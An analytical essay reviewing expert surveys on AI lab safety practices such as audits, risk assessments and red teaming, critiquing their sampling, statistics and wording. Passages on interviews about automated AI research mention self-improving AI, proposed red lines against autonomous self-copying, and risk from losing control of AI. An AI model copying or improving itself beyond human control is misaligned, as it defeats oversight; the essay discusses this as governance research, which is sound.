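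The team invited 303 experts in August 2024, and 76 of them (25%) completed the survey. The analysis excludes another 29 who started but didn't finish. The sample was purposive, like the one in 2023, but drew on a wider range of fields. Only 38% of respondents specialised in AI safety. The others worked on AI in connection with democracy, critical infrastructure, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Six respondents (7.9%) came from industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited.

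The low share of respondents from industry is a weakness for judging what is practical inside a company, as the authors acknowledge. But it makes the survey a useful check on the 2023 results, because six industry respondents can't have raised the averages much by approving of their own employers' practices.

Respondents considered 27 measures that providers of large general-purpose models could take. They said how far they agreed that each would effectively reduce four kinds of risk drawn from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and harmful bias and discrimination. The team told them to assume that the law required the measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it.

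The descriptions were more detailed than the 2023 statements. A pre-deployment risk assessment had to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, include dangerous capability evaluations, involve experts in the relevant fields, and inform the decision to deploy. Third-party auditors needed enough technical access to test the model, for example by training it further.

The paper recommends prioritizing eight measures. The table shows the share of experts who agreed that each would work, for the risks where agreement was lowest and highest.

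| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 70% | 86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing procedure | 63% | 83% |
| Third-party pre-deployment model audits | 62% | 87% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as board risk committees | 59% | 79% |
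| Risk thresholds set by a third party | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

Risk assessments and audits did well, but the figures are some way below 98%, even though respondents assumed good execution and a competent regulator. For at least one of the four risks, 38% of the experts did not agree that audits would be effective. In the comments, several people thought audits would struggle to detect bias or harms that develop slowly, and others pointed out that auditors have no standard methods. A common worry about risk assessments was that companies would do them internally and have an incentive to find the model ready to deploy.

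Respondents also picked the ten measures that they thought would work best in combination. Almost two-thirds included third-party audits, well above the roughly 37% expected if everyone had picked ten of the 27 measures at random. The paper's cut-off for priority measures, 40%, is only slightly above that chance level, so it is not very demanding.

The abstract singles out incident reporting, audits and risk assessments because more than 60% of experts agreed on them for every risk and more than 40% put them in their top ten. In the paper's figures, whistleblower protections and outside assessment of testing also meet both thresholds. Audits and risk assessments are therefore near the top of the ranking, but in a larger group than the abstract implies.

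The results on feasibility are weaker than they look. The paper reports that at least 91% of experts considered every measure technically feasible, with 98% for audits and 99% for pre-deployment risk assessments. But respondents didn't rate feasibility separately. They could tick "not feasible" if they thought the science was too immature, and the team counted everyone who didn't tick it as believing that the measure was feasible. Some of those people may not have thought about feasibility, and only 24 of the 76 respondents commented on it. The option also didn't cover whether a measure was affordable or politically realistic.

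Uuk and colleagues caution that a high percentage does not necessarily mean respondents support adopting a measure, since the survey did not ask them to weigh the costs. They also think that telling respondents to assume good execution may have made the measures look more effective than they would be in practice. One of the 15 participants in their pilot survey said that audits were "only powerful if acceptable risk is defined" and if models that failed could not go on sale.

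How the team chose its measures probably raised the scores too. The team looked for measures that experts had already recommended for similar risks or that had worked in related fields, then cut the list from 37 to 27 after the pilot and a workshop. Avoiding jumps in capability, one of the least popular practices in 2023, was on the longer list but not the final one.

The two expert surveys disagree in places. In 2023, 94% of respondents wanted labs to assess risks before training a model. The 2024 survey included such assessments among its 27 measures, but they were not among the eight priorities, and some experts commented that nobody can yet forecast a model's abilities well enough to do them properly. The 2023 respondents also very strongly supported having a large share of staff work on safety, but Uuk and colleagues report that their 2024 respondents thought less of measures like this,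 which rely only on a company's internal processes. Both differences make sense if the 2023 respondents were approving of good intentions, while the 2024 respondents had to think about results.

### What counts as evidence of harm

Experts who agree that labs should assess risks may still disagree about how to measure them. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, mostly recruiting them through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They asked how useful it was to study people directly, through interviews, experiments or fieldwork, rather than only testing the model.

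Respondents generally agreed that research on people was valuable, but technical researchers, who made up about a third of the sample, tended to value it less than the others. Lack of time, money and participants also held this kind of work back. The same disagreement could easily arise in a risk assessment, though the survey wasn't about company practices. A lab can test whether its chatbot produces persuasive falsehoods without involving the public, but it has to study users to find out whether they believe those falsehoods or come to depend on the chatbot emotionally.

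Field and colleagues interviewed lab and university researchers and found a different disagreement, over which forms of governance would be appropriate for AI that speeds up AI research.

### Which results recur

More safety research has the broadest support. About seven in ten conference authors wanted it in surveys in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024, which together reached several thousand people.

Specialists supported pre-deployment risk assessments, outside audits of models and incident reporting in two surveys, one of 51 people and one of 76. The first group thought labs should do these things, and most of the second thought they would help. But the surveys aren't fully independent, because Noemi Dreksler worked on both, as well as on the 2019 conference survey, and Uuk and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as a source for many of their measures, including risk assessments and audits. It is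 also unclear how far ordinary machine-learning researchers share these views, because Zhang and colleagues did not ask about audits or pre-deployment assessments, and the AI Impacts question on safety priorities is only about research.

Doubts about leaving companies to police themselves appear in both the 2019 trust scores and the 2024 comments about conflicts of interest.

Other findings depend on a single survey. The 59% support for an hour-long review before publication comes only from the 2019 survey, and the near-unanimous agreement about feasibility comes only from the 2024 one. The 2024 survey did not list external red teaming as a separate measure, although many respondents mentioned it as a useful part of an audit. It also left out governance audits and risk assessments before internal deployment, so the evidence that experts support those two practices still comes from optional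 questions in the 2023 survey, each answered by fewer than 40 people.

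## Who answered, and do lab staff differ from everyone else?

Of the surveys covered so far, only the 2023 one got a large share of its answers from people who worked at AI labs, who made up 25 of its 51 respondents. Thirteen respondents worked at universities, 13 at think tanks or nonprofits, and three elsewhere. Three preferred not to say, and nobody worked in government. The numbers add up to 57 because people could choose more than one sector.

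Schuett and colleagues published the names of the 33 respondents who gave permission. Eleven listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one listed Anthropic, but none listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. That leaves about 13 lab staff among the 18 anonymous respondents. The number is approximate because three of the named respondents didn't list an employer. Some of the 13 may have worked at OpenAI, but outsiders can't check. If the anonymous lab staff resembled the named ones, nearly all the lab respondents worked at Google DeepMind.

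Many of the named respondents worked on AI safety or governance. Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, for example, had recently written about the strategy of its alignment team, which tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. The named respondents from outside the labs include two people from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, and one from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey.

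The survey is decent evidence of what such specialists thought in spring 2023, but much weaker evidence of what lab employees in general thought. Someone whose job is to test models for dangerous abilities has an obvious reason to think labs should do so, and a product manager whose launch the tests would delay might disagree.

The authors acknowledge that their invitation list was probably biased towards experts they knew. They suggest that future surveys include more junior people and specialists from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. The Unjournal's managers, who commissioned two evaluations of the survey, also call for a similar survey that takes sample selection and question design more seriously, in their post *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety*.

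### The 41 experts who didn't reply

The team invited 92 people, and 51 answered. Fifty of them agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment. Agreement among all 92 could therefore be anywhere from 54%, if none of the other 41 would have agreed, to 99%, if all of them would have.

Both extremes are implausible. If half of the 41 had agreed, the total would be about 77%, and it would fall below 90% only if at least nine of them didn't agree. Some of the 41 were probably busy, or worked for companies that discouraged them from answering. But some may have ignored the invitation because they thought the subject was overblown, and they would be the most likely to disagree.

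The limits are much wider for the optional statements, which fewer people answered:

| Labs should... | Agreed | Answered | Lowest possible share of the 92 | Highest possible share of the 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 50 | 51 | 54% | 99% |
| Commission outside audits of governance | 32 | 37 | 35% | 95% |
| Treat internal deployment like external deployment | 28 | 36 | 30% | 91% |

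Even if none of the experts who didn't respond supported pre-deployment risk assessment, a majority of the 92 invited experts did. The same is true of 15 other practices, including model audits and red teaming. For the remaining 34, including governance audits, whether a majority of the 92 supported them depends on the views of those who didn't respond.

The margin of error that pollsters normally report doesn't apply here, because the respondents weren't a random sample. The authors chose whom to invite, and the experts chose whether to answer. If 50 of 51 people drawn at random from a large population had agreed, the usual 95% interval would run from about 90% to nearly 100%. But that interval accounts only for chance differences between random samples, and a larger sample chosen the way this one was could be just as unrepresentative.

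The survey paper's confidence intervals for its mean scores have the same limitation. The limits in the table also cover only the 92 people on the invitation list, not anyone the team didn't think to invite.

### Labs, universities and civil society

Lab staff agreed with the survey's statements more than other respondents did, on average. On a scale from −2 to 2, Schuett and colleagues report a mean of 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for civil society (think tanks and nonprofits) and 1.16 for academics. They report that lab staff differed significantly from each of the other two groups, and suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly. But they found no statistically significant difference between sectors on any single statement.

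There are two reasons to doubt the overall difference. One is how the team seems to have tested it. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs every member of one group with every member of the other. U is the number of pairs in which the member of the first group has the higher score, with ties counting as half. The paper reports a U of 325,295, but 25 lab staff and 13 academics make only 25 × 13 = 325 pairs, so U can't be higher than 325.

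The most likely explanation is that the team entered every individual rating into the test, rather than one average per person. Twenty-five people rating 50 statements each would produce 1,250 ratings, and 13 people would produce 650, so the result could be at most 812,500, the number of possible pairs. The result for labs and academics is within that limit, but the result for labs and civil society, 1,106,715, exceeds it. Either the team compared groups other than the ones it describes, or the paper contains a mistake.

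Pooling the ratings matters because the test treats them as independent, but some people tick "strongly agree" for almost everything. If three such people worked at labs, the test would count up to 150 high ratings as if 150 different people had given them. Survey statisticians estimate the effect with the formula 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's ratings. Respondents gave about 45 ratings each on average. If ρ were 0.1, the formula would give 5.4, so 1,000 ratings would carry about as much information as 185 independent ones.

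The test therefore makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. The difference between the sectors could still be real. A sounder test would calculate each person's average and compare the 25 lab averages with the 13 academic ones. Outsiders can't do this, because the published data omits respondents' sectors to protect their anonymity.

The other reason for doubt is that the paper's own breakdown by sector doesn't show the same gap. Averaging each sector's mean ratings over all 50 statements gives about 1.42 for lab staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, so academics are level with lab staff or slightly ahead. Giving more weight to the statements that more people answered doesn't reproduce the gap either, because academics rated those statements more highly than the optional ones.

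The breakdown also lists 11 academics and 11 people from civil society instead of 13 each, perhaps because it counts people who chose two sectors under only one of them. But it matches the paper's text on individual statements, so the mistake is more likely to be in the overall means. Until someone reanalyses the data, it's best not to conclude that lab staff were keener than academics.

The individual statements give a more interesting picture, although none of these differences was statistically significant:

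| Labs should... | Lab staff (mean) | Everyone else (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Commission external red teams | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| Publish results of internal risk assessments | 1.65 | 1.17 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.38 | 0.90 |
| Commission outside audits of governance | 1.30 | 1.42 |
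| Let other labs scrutinise models | 1.22 | 0.25 |
| Have an internal audit team that reports to the board | 1.12 | 1.55 |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.23 |

Lab staff and everyone else gave almost the same scores to risk assessment, model audits and red teaming. Lab staff were more willing to open their models to other researchers, and less keen on dealing with governments or on pausing development when a model is found to be dangerous. These differences could be due to chance, because even if the groups didn't differ at all, we would expect two or three of 50 comparisons to pass the usual 5% significance test. They are therefore only weak evidence that lab staff trust fellow researchers more than officials.

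The team corrected for this by setting a stricter threshold. With 50 statements, even the clearest difference would count as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than once in a thousand times. With so few people in each group, a real difference of half a point could easily miss that threshold. The authors warn that their tests may lack sensitivity, so finding no significant differences is weak evidence that the sectors agreed.

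They also used a clustering algorithm to look for groups of people with similar answers, sectors and genders. The four groups it produced overlapped too much to be informative. The survey was too small to show whether lab staff held a distinctive set of views in 2023.

### Interviews about AI that does AI research

Field and colleagues found a clearer division between labs and universities on a different subject, AI systems that could take over AI research. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and also asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster each time. Seven interviewees worked at an AI lab, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two were at nonprofits.

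The team found seven of the 25 interviewees through papers on subjects such as self-improving AI, and eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts and interviewees' recommendations. The team asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them, which should have made the sample more varied. But most of these researchers had published on the subject or knew someone who thought it worth discussing, so they were probably more interested in it than AI researchers in general.

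According to the study's abstract, 20 of the 25 (80%) identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) interprets the study's chart of risk ratings as showing that 14 of the 25 (56%) considered it a serious or primary risk.

A count like this depends on how someone classifies a long conversation. Severin Field, the first author, developed the categories alone, so the team couldn't check whether a second person would have sorted the answers the same way. For the charts, the team had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read the transcripts and classify each person's position. The 20 and the 14 may come from different readings of the same interviews.

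In 18 interviews, people described automated AI research as a risk that makes other risks worse, because it would speed up progress on every capability at once. For example, an AI that is better at designing AI could soon lead to one that is better at cyberattacks. In 17, interviewees worried that regulators, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. The abstract lists the concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but the results section reports it in only six interviews.

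Interviewees mostly agreed on how automation would begin. Seventeen described a similar progression, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a research project, and eventually runs whole projects. Most lab researchers expected steady improvement to be enough to get there, while academics more often saw major obstacles, such as coming up with original ideas or judging which ideas are good.

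The two groups' views overlapped. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab researcher thought change would be gradual and visible rather than explosive. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, although doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

Researchers on each side had explanations for the other's views. One former lab researcher said that people inside labs had repeatedly seen sceptical arguments turn out wrong. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI and a culture that rewards criticism. One PhD student said that people who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". All the lab researchers said that their colleagues discussed it regularly and were encouraged to do so.

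It's hard to tell from this who is better informed. Lab researchers may know more because they see unreleased models. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a lab, as some lab interviewees acknowledged, and labs want to impress investors. Academics who keep quiet to protect their reputations may make universities seem more sceptical than they are.

The interviews are also more than a year old. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. Some of the academics who saw major obstacles in 2025 might see fewer now.

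### Would labs keep such systems to themselves?

A safety check tied to public release does not cover a model that a lab never releases. According to the abstract of Field and colleagues' paper, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable coding and research systems for internal use. The results section gives a lower share on a similar question. Of the 20 people with a clear view, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend.

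People who expected secrecy mainly gave commercial reasons. In 12 interviews, they said that releasing such a model would help competitors. In ten, they pointed out that labs have limited computing power, so serving customers leaves less for their own research. One former lab researcher thought that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1,000,000 in salaries.

The most common argument on the other side was that labs need money. A startup founder said that researchers underestimate how much labs depend on raising billions of dollars from investors, who want growing revenue. Others thought that the government would step in, or that secrets would leak when employees changed jobs. A PhD student suggested a compromise that might appeal to labs, in which they keep the strongest model to themselves and sell smaller ones trained to imitate it.

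### Red lines and transparency

The interviewers also asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. For example, they discussed a proposed international treaty that would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously. Interviewees were split on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with putting them into practice.

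One problem is that a limit such as "no autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure. A score on a particular test is easy to measure, but a harmless model could pass the test and a dangerous one could fail it. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit said that making a red line more concrete disconnects it from the risk it is supposed to address.

Enforcement is another problem. A lab researcher expected that checking everyone's compliance would be "a nightmare", and some interviewees thought it would require unjustifiable surveillance. Timing is also difficult, because a limit that is too strict too early blocks useful work, while one that comes too late is useless.

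Many of the sceptics preferred transparency. They most often suggested compulsory reports on how far labs had automated their research, more outside visibility into the models labs use internally, and continued human oversight. These rules don't require anyone to decide in advance which level of capability is too dangerous. But reporting alone doesn't stop a lab, so someone still has to decide what to do if a report reveals a danger.

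According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency measures, while according to the results section, five clearly preferred them to fixed limits. Both could be true, since someone can want both transparency measures and fixed limits. The interview guide had no question specifically about transparency, so participants who didn't mention it may not have opposed it. Several raised it themselves, which suggests that they cared about it but doesn't show that almost all participants supported it.

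Rating scales would have hidden much of the reasoning behind people's answers. One lab researcher opposed fixed limits because AI might reach them and turn out to be harmless. Others objected because they thought enforcement would be oppressive. All of them could have ticked "somewhat disagree" on a five-point scale, but evidence that a limit tracked real danger might persuade the first and wouldn't address the others' objection. A former lab researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", a view that is hard to express as a rating.

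Respondents to the 2023 survey could have had similar disagreements that its statement on pausing didn't reveal. The statement applied to models with "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", and each respondent had to decide what was sufficient, so someone who opposed every specific red line the interviewers could name might still have strongly agreed with it.

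## How much do the answers depend on the wording?

The statement on pausing was typical of the 2023 survey, which asked respondents how far they agreed with short, general statements. High agreement can come from real support for a practice, but it can also come from a habit of agreeing, wording that makes agreement easy, or the omission of any drawbacks. Each explanation needs its own evidence, because a habit of agreeing could explain only a little of the 98% figure, while the omission of drawbacks could explain a lot.

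### The habit of agreeing

In survey research, acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Researchers can detect it by giving each of two contradictory statements to a different random group. *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* (Schuman and Presser, 1977) tested for this and other effects of question format in national samples of Americans.

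*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports an experiment by Schuman and Presser. One group was asked whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. Another was asked whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Someone who blames individuals should agree with the first statement and disagree with the second, so the two percentages should match. But 59.6% agreed with the first statement, and only 43.2% disagreed with the second.

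One simple way to interpret the 16.4-point gap is to assume that a share *a* of people agree with any statement, and a share *p* of the rest blame individuals. Then *a* + (1 − *a*)*p* agree with the statement blaming individuals, and (1 − *a*)*p* disagree with the one blaming social conditions. The difference is *a*, so about one person in six agreed regardless of content. This model is crude, because this tendency is probably stronger on some questions than on others.

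Other researchers have found similar effects. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) describes a test in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The test compared an agree-disagree statement about women in politics with a version offering two opposing views. The format affected the answers in 1974 and generally did so again in 1982. In research on misinformation, acquiescence bias can make false beliefs look more common than they are. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* looked at 28 studies that asked about a conspiracy theory or other false claim, and found that 27 used agree-disagree, yes-no or true-false questions.

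Agreeing with any of the 50 statements in the 2023 survey meant supporting caution, even when the statement was that labs should *not* do something. Any tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content would therefore have raised every score. The survey had no reversed statements, such as "AGI labs should be free to deploy powerful models without outside audits", that could have been used to measure this effect.

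Acquiescence can't have raised the highest scores very far, though. If the 51 experts were as acquiescent as the Americans in the crime experiment, about eight of them would have agreed with anything. Of the other 43, 42 agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, which is still 98%. Even if all eight actually opposed risk assessments, 42 of the 51, or 82%, would be in favour.

The same correction lowers support more for the less popular practices. Of the 38 people who rated notifying other labs before deployment, 16 agreed. If six of those 16 tend to agree with any statement, excluding them leaves 10 of 32 in agreement, and support falls from 42% to 31%.

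The experts were probably less likely than the public to agree with a statement just because it was put to them. They were answering questions about their own field, whereas people responding to the crime statements had to choose between two explanations when many would have accepted both. Schuman and Presser found that the effect of the agree-disagree format varied with education, so a figure from a national sample may not apply to researchers. Most of the experts who rated notifying other labs also did not agree with it, so they were not simply agreeing with everything.

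The survey also let people easily avoid agreeing by choosing the midpoint of the scale or "I don't know". In experiments that Kalton and Schuman review, offering a middle answer raised the share of neutral replies by 10 to 49 percentage points, and asking people beforehand whether they had an opinion typically raised "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 points. But on pre-deployment risk assessment, only one of 51 experts chose the midpoint and nobody chose "I don't know".

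### What the statements leave out

An expert can sincerely agree with a statement without committing to much. The audit statement, for example, doesn't specify which models are powerful, how long an audit should take, who pays for it, or what a lab must do if its model fails.

The wording also doesn't specify when labs should start. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have read the statements as applying "as we approach AGI". Those respondents could strongly agree with audits but see no need for one in 2023.

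The paper concedes that this abstraction probably raised agreement. Several statements also used words that respondents could interpret to suit their own views, such as "appropriate" safety restrictions and "adequate" measures against espionage. It is hard to oppose appropriate restrictions, because anyone who thinks a restriction goes too far can call it inappropriate.

The survey offers a rough test of how much this matters, because it asked about restrictions in general and then about particular ways of releasing a model:

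| Labs should... | Mean (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Put appropriate safety restrictions on powerful models | 1.8 |
| Deploy powerful models in stages, starting with fewer users | 1.3 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe | 1.3 |
| Strongly consider deploying powerful models only through an API | 1.2 |

An API (application programming interface) lets customers send requests to a model on the company's computers without getting their own copy. The drop from 1.8 to between 1.2 and 1.3 suggests that experts supported specific restrictions less strongly than restrictions in general. The authors explain the drop slightly differently. They suspect that the statements about particular strategies were too general, because the right strategy depends on the model and its circumstances. Under either explanation, an expert can want restrictions on every powerful model and still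 object to imposing any one restriction on all of them.

Details that add a burden tend to reduce support for a statement, but not always. Nobody disagreed that labs should check who their customers are before letting them use powerful models, which is a fairly concrete demand, though the mean score was only about 1.4. Details that provide an exception can increase support. The statement on publishing internal risk assessments excused labs where publication would "unduly reveal proprietary information" or create significant risk, and it would probably have scored lower than 1.43 without that exception.

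None of the 50 statements mentions how much time, money or market share a lab would lose by adopting a practice. The survey therefore can't show whether respondents would still support red teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed a release, a question the evaluator raises in *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*.

The experts did consider such costs when they discussed how to implement the practices. At the workshop held while the survey was open, participants said that labs might give up profit for safety only if other labs did too. They also said that labs had an incentive to race, believing that if they didn't build AGI first, someone less responsible would. Another obstacle they listed was that the field lacked proper criteria for judging model audits.

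The plural in "AGI labs should" may have helped respondents set these worries aside. They could read the audit statement as a rule for all labs at once, in which case every company would wait for its auditors and none would lose ground to the others. They could also read it as advice to each lab regardless of what the rest do, and a lab that followed it alone could fall well behind. A respondent could strongly agree with the statement on the first reading and hesitate on the second, and the results don't show which reading people had in mind.

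Experiments on other subjects suggest that answers often change a lot when a question names what Kalton and Schuman call a substantive alternative, as in "do you favour X or Y?" Adding what they call a token alternative, as in "do you favour or oppose X?", generally makes little difference. The 2023 survey's scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", offers a token alternative. A substantive version might ask whether a lab should spend the last three months before release on an outside audit or on more testing by its own staff.

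Kalton and Schuman also report an objection to such comparisons: a substantive alternative can raise new issues and so change the choice people face. That seems right for audits. Someone can consistently support audits in general but oppose them if they mean a three-month delay, and neither answer is more genuine than the other. The 98% result can therefore be accurate but of little use to a regulator trying to gauge support for a costly rule. In their 2024 survey, Uuk and colleagues asked about effectiveness and feasibility but not whether a measure was worth its cost, so their results don't measure that support either.

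### Phrases that affected single statements

The statement on APIs said that labs "should strongly consider" releasing powerful models only through an API, whereas the other statements said that labs should do something, not just consider it. An expert who thought that customers should sometimes get their own copy of a model could still agree that labs should consider API-only release. Schuett and colleagues regret the wording and think that agreement might otherwise have been lower. The mean of 1.2 therefore probably overstates support for an API-only rule, and it doesn't show that experts liked such a rule about as much as staged deployment.

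The statements on information security standards and enterprise risk management were phrased alike, and both named published standards as examples, but their means were 1.5 and 1.0 respectively.

The statements' shared phrasing can't easily explain the gap, but the risk management statement had an extra condition that could matter. It said that the framework should "primarily focus on the lab's impact on society", so a respondent who liked enterprise risk management but wanted it to cover fraud and lawsuits too had no way to say so.

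The authors think the named examples were too specific, which led many people to answer "I don't know". They therefore criticise their survey both for being abstract and, in two places, for being too detailed. A statement can have both problems if it names a document that few respondents have read and doesn't specify what a lab would have to do to comply with it.

The incident-reporting statement combined two proposals, reporting to governments and reporting to other labs. An expert who wanted labs to tell the government but not their competitors had to give one rating for both, so the high mean of 1.72 doesn't show that experts supported both proposals equally.

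Labels can mislead readers even when the full statement is clear. The authors originally called one statement "No open-sourcing", although it allowed labs to open-source a model they could show to be sufficiently safe. They renamed it "no unsafe open-sourcing" in the paper to avoid misunderstandings. Someone who saw only the old label in a chart might have thought experts wanted a ban on all open-sourcing.

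Kalton and Schuman say that small changes in wording can shift the answers to opinion questions, so experienced analysts don't take the overall percentages too seriously. They prefer to compare groups of respondents, assuming the wording affects each group equally and its effect cancels out. This assumption is often reasonable, but in some experiments the wording also changed the differences between groups.

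A similar approach works for comparing practices. The red-teaming statement matches the audit statement almost word for word, so most effects of phrasing should cancel out between them. The governance statement, that labs "should commission third-party audits of their governance structures", is nearly as close to the audit statement. The lower support for governance audits (1.34, against 1.80 for model audits) is therefore better evidence of a real preference than the gap between either score and the score for the softened API statement. It is also better evidence than the 98% figure alone, which depends on the format of the whole survey.

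### What happened when AI Impacts varied its questions

Wording affects AI researchers' answers too. AI Impacts has tested this repeatedly by giving different versions of a question to random groups of conference and journal authors. In its 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, half of the respondents estimated how likely a milestone was within a fixed period, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

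The two versions produced different forecasts, although they should have roughly agreed. One milestone was high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group given fixed years forecast a 50% chance of reaching it within 34 years, while the group given fixed probabilities forecast a 50% chance within 17 years. In 2016 and 2022, the fixed-years version also produced later dates.

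AI Impacts doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight, which produces the widely quoted forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. The 17-year gap between the versions is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which received far more attention. The shift is still informative because both rounds combined the same two versions. But a newspaper that compared a fixed-years figure from one survey with a fixed-probabilities figure from another could easily report a trend that didn't exist.

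A larger gap appeared between questions about tasks and questions about occupations. Asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, researchers gave 2047 as the date for a 50% chance. Asked when they would be able to do so for every *occupation*, another group gave 2116. The authors find this surprising, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The gap has appeared in every round:

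| Round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024, in Portfolio | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The whole gap can't be attributed to one word, because the questions also differed in other ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains that only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a difficult example could have made them more cautious about "all occupations".

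AI Impacts also asked about extinction in three ways in 2023. Each person saw only one version:

| Probability of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power, from... | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

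These answers are fairly close together, but people on average gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of advanced AI than to extinction from AI advances of any kind. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. The difference in means, 3.2 points, is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it's probably not due to chance. Mentioning loss of control may have made some people think of a scenario they hadn't considered when they read the more general question.

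The difference looks bigger in the medians than in the means. People tend to give round numbers, so a modest change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. In the latest round, the median for the general question was itself 10%, according to Portfolio. A reader who sees 5% in one article and 10% in another can't tell whether opinion has changed without checking which question each figure came from.

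Wording can have much larger effects outside this group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a study in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower after they saw the odds of some very unlikely events. The paper's authors think that AI researchers' expertise and training in numbers might reduce this effect.

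All of these results concern forecasts, not support for audits or risk assessments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of ways to predict progress in AI, also warns of significant framing effects in expert surveys, but again in the context of forecasts. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which asked some AI researchers a fixed-date question and others a fixed-probability one, is also about forecasts. The effects are probably not the same size for questions about safety practices. Few people already have a number in mind for the chance of extinction, so they construct one on the spot, based partly on how the question is worded. A specialist who has worked on audits for years already has an opinion about them, though she may not have decided how long a delay she would accept.

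The closest test of how wording affects answers to a safety question found no significant effect. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave each respondent one of two definitions of that research. The definitions were identical except that one included work on identifying and reducing bias as an extra example. Among 1,329 respondents, the two groups' average answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.564). The 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.08, which rules out anything but a small effect.

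That is mildly reassuring about the finding that 70% wanted more safety research, but the change only added a fifth example to a list of four, and neither definition mentioned a trade-off. The question was also about research rather than company conduct. None of the studies described so far randomised the wording when asking researchers about audits, red teaming or another company practice, although other studies may have.

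### Putting a price on the audit

Such an experiment would be easy to design. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, would rate the original statement: "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." The other half would rate a version that continued: "even if the audit delays the release by three months and a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime." Because of the random assignment, any difference in ratings beyond chance would come from the wording.

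The number of people needed depends on how far support would fall. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who agree with each version, the usual approximation for the number of people per version is:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. One is a 5% significance level, which limits how often the experiment would report a difference when there was none. The other is 80% power, which means that the experiment would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. With 98% support for the original statement, the requirements are:

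| True support for the costly version | People per version | Total | Invitations at the 2023 response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 23 | 46 | About 80 |
| 80% | 44 | 88 | About 160 |
| 90% | 134 | 268 | About 480 |
| 95% | 585 | 1,170 | About 2,110 |

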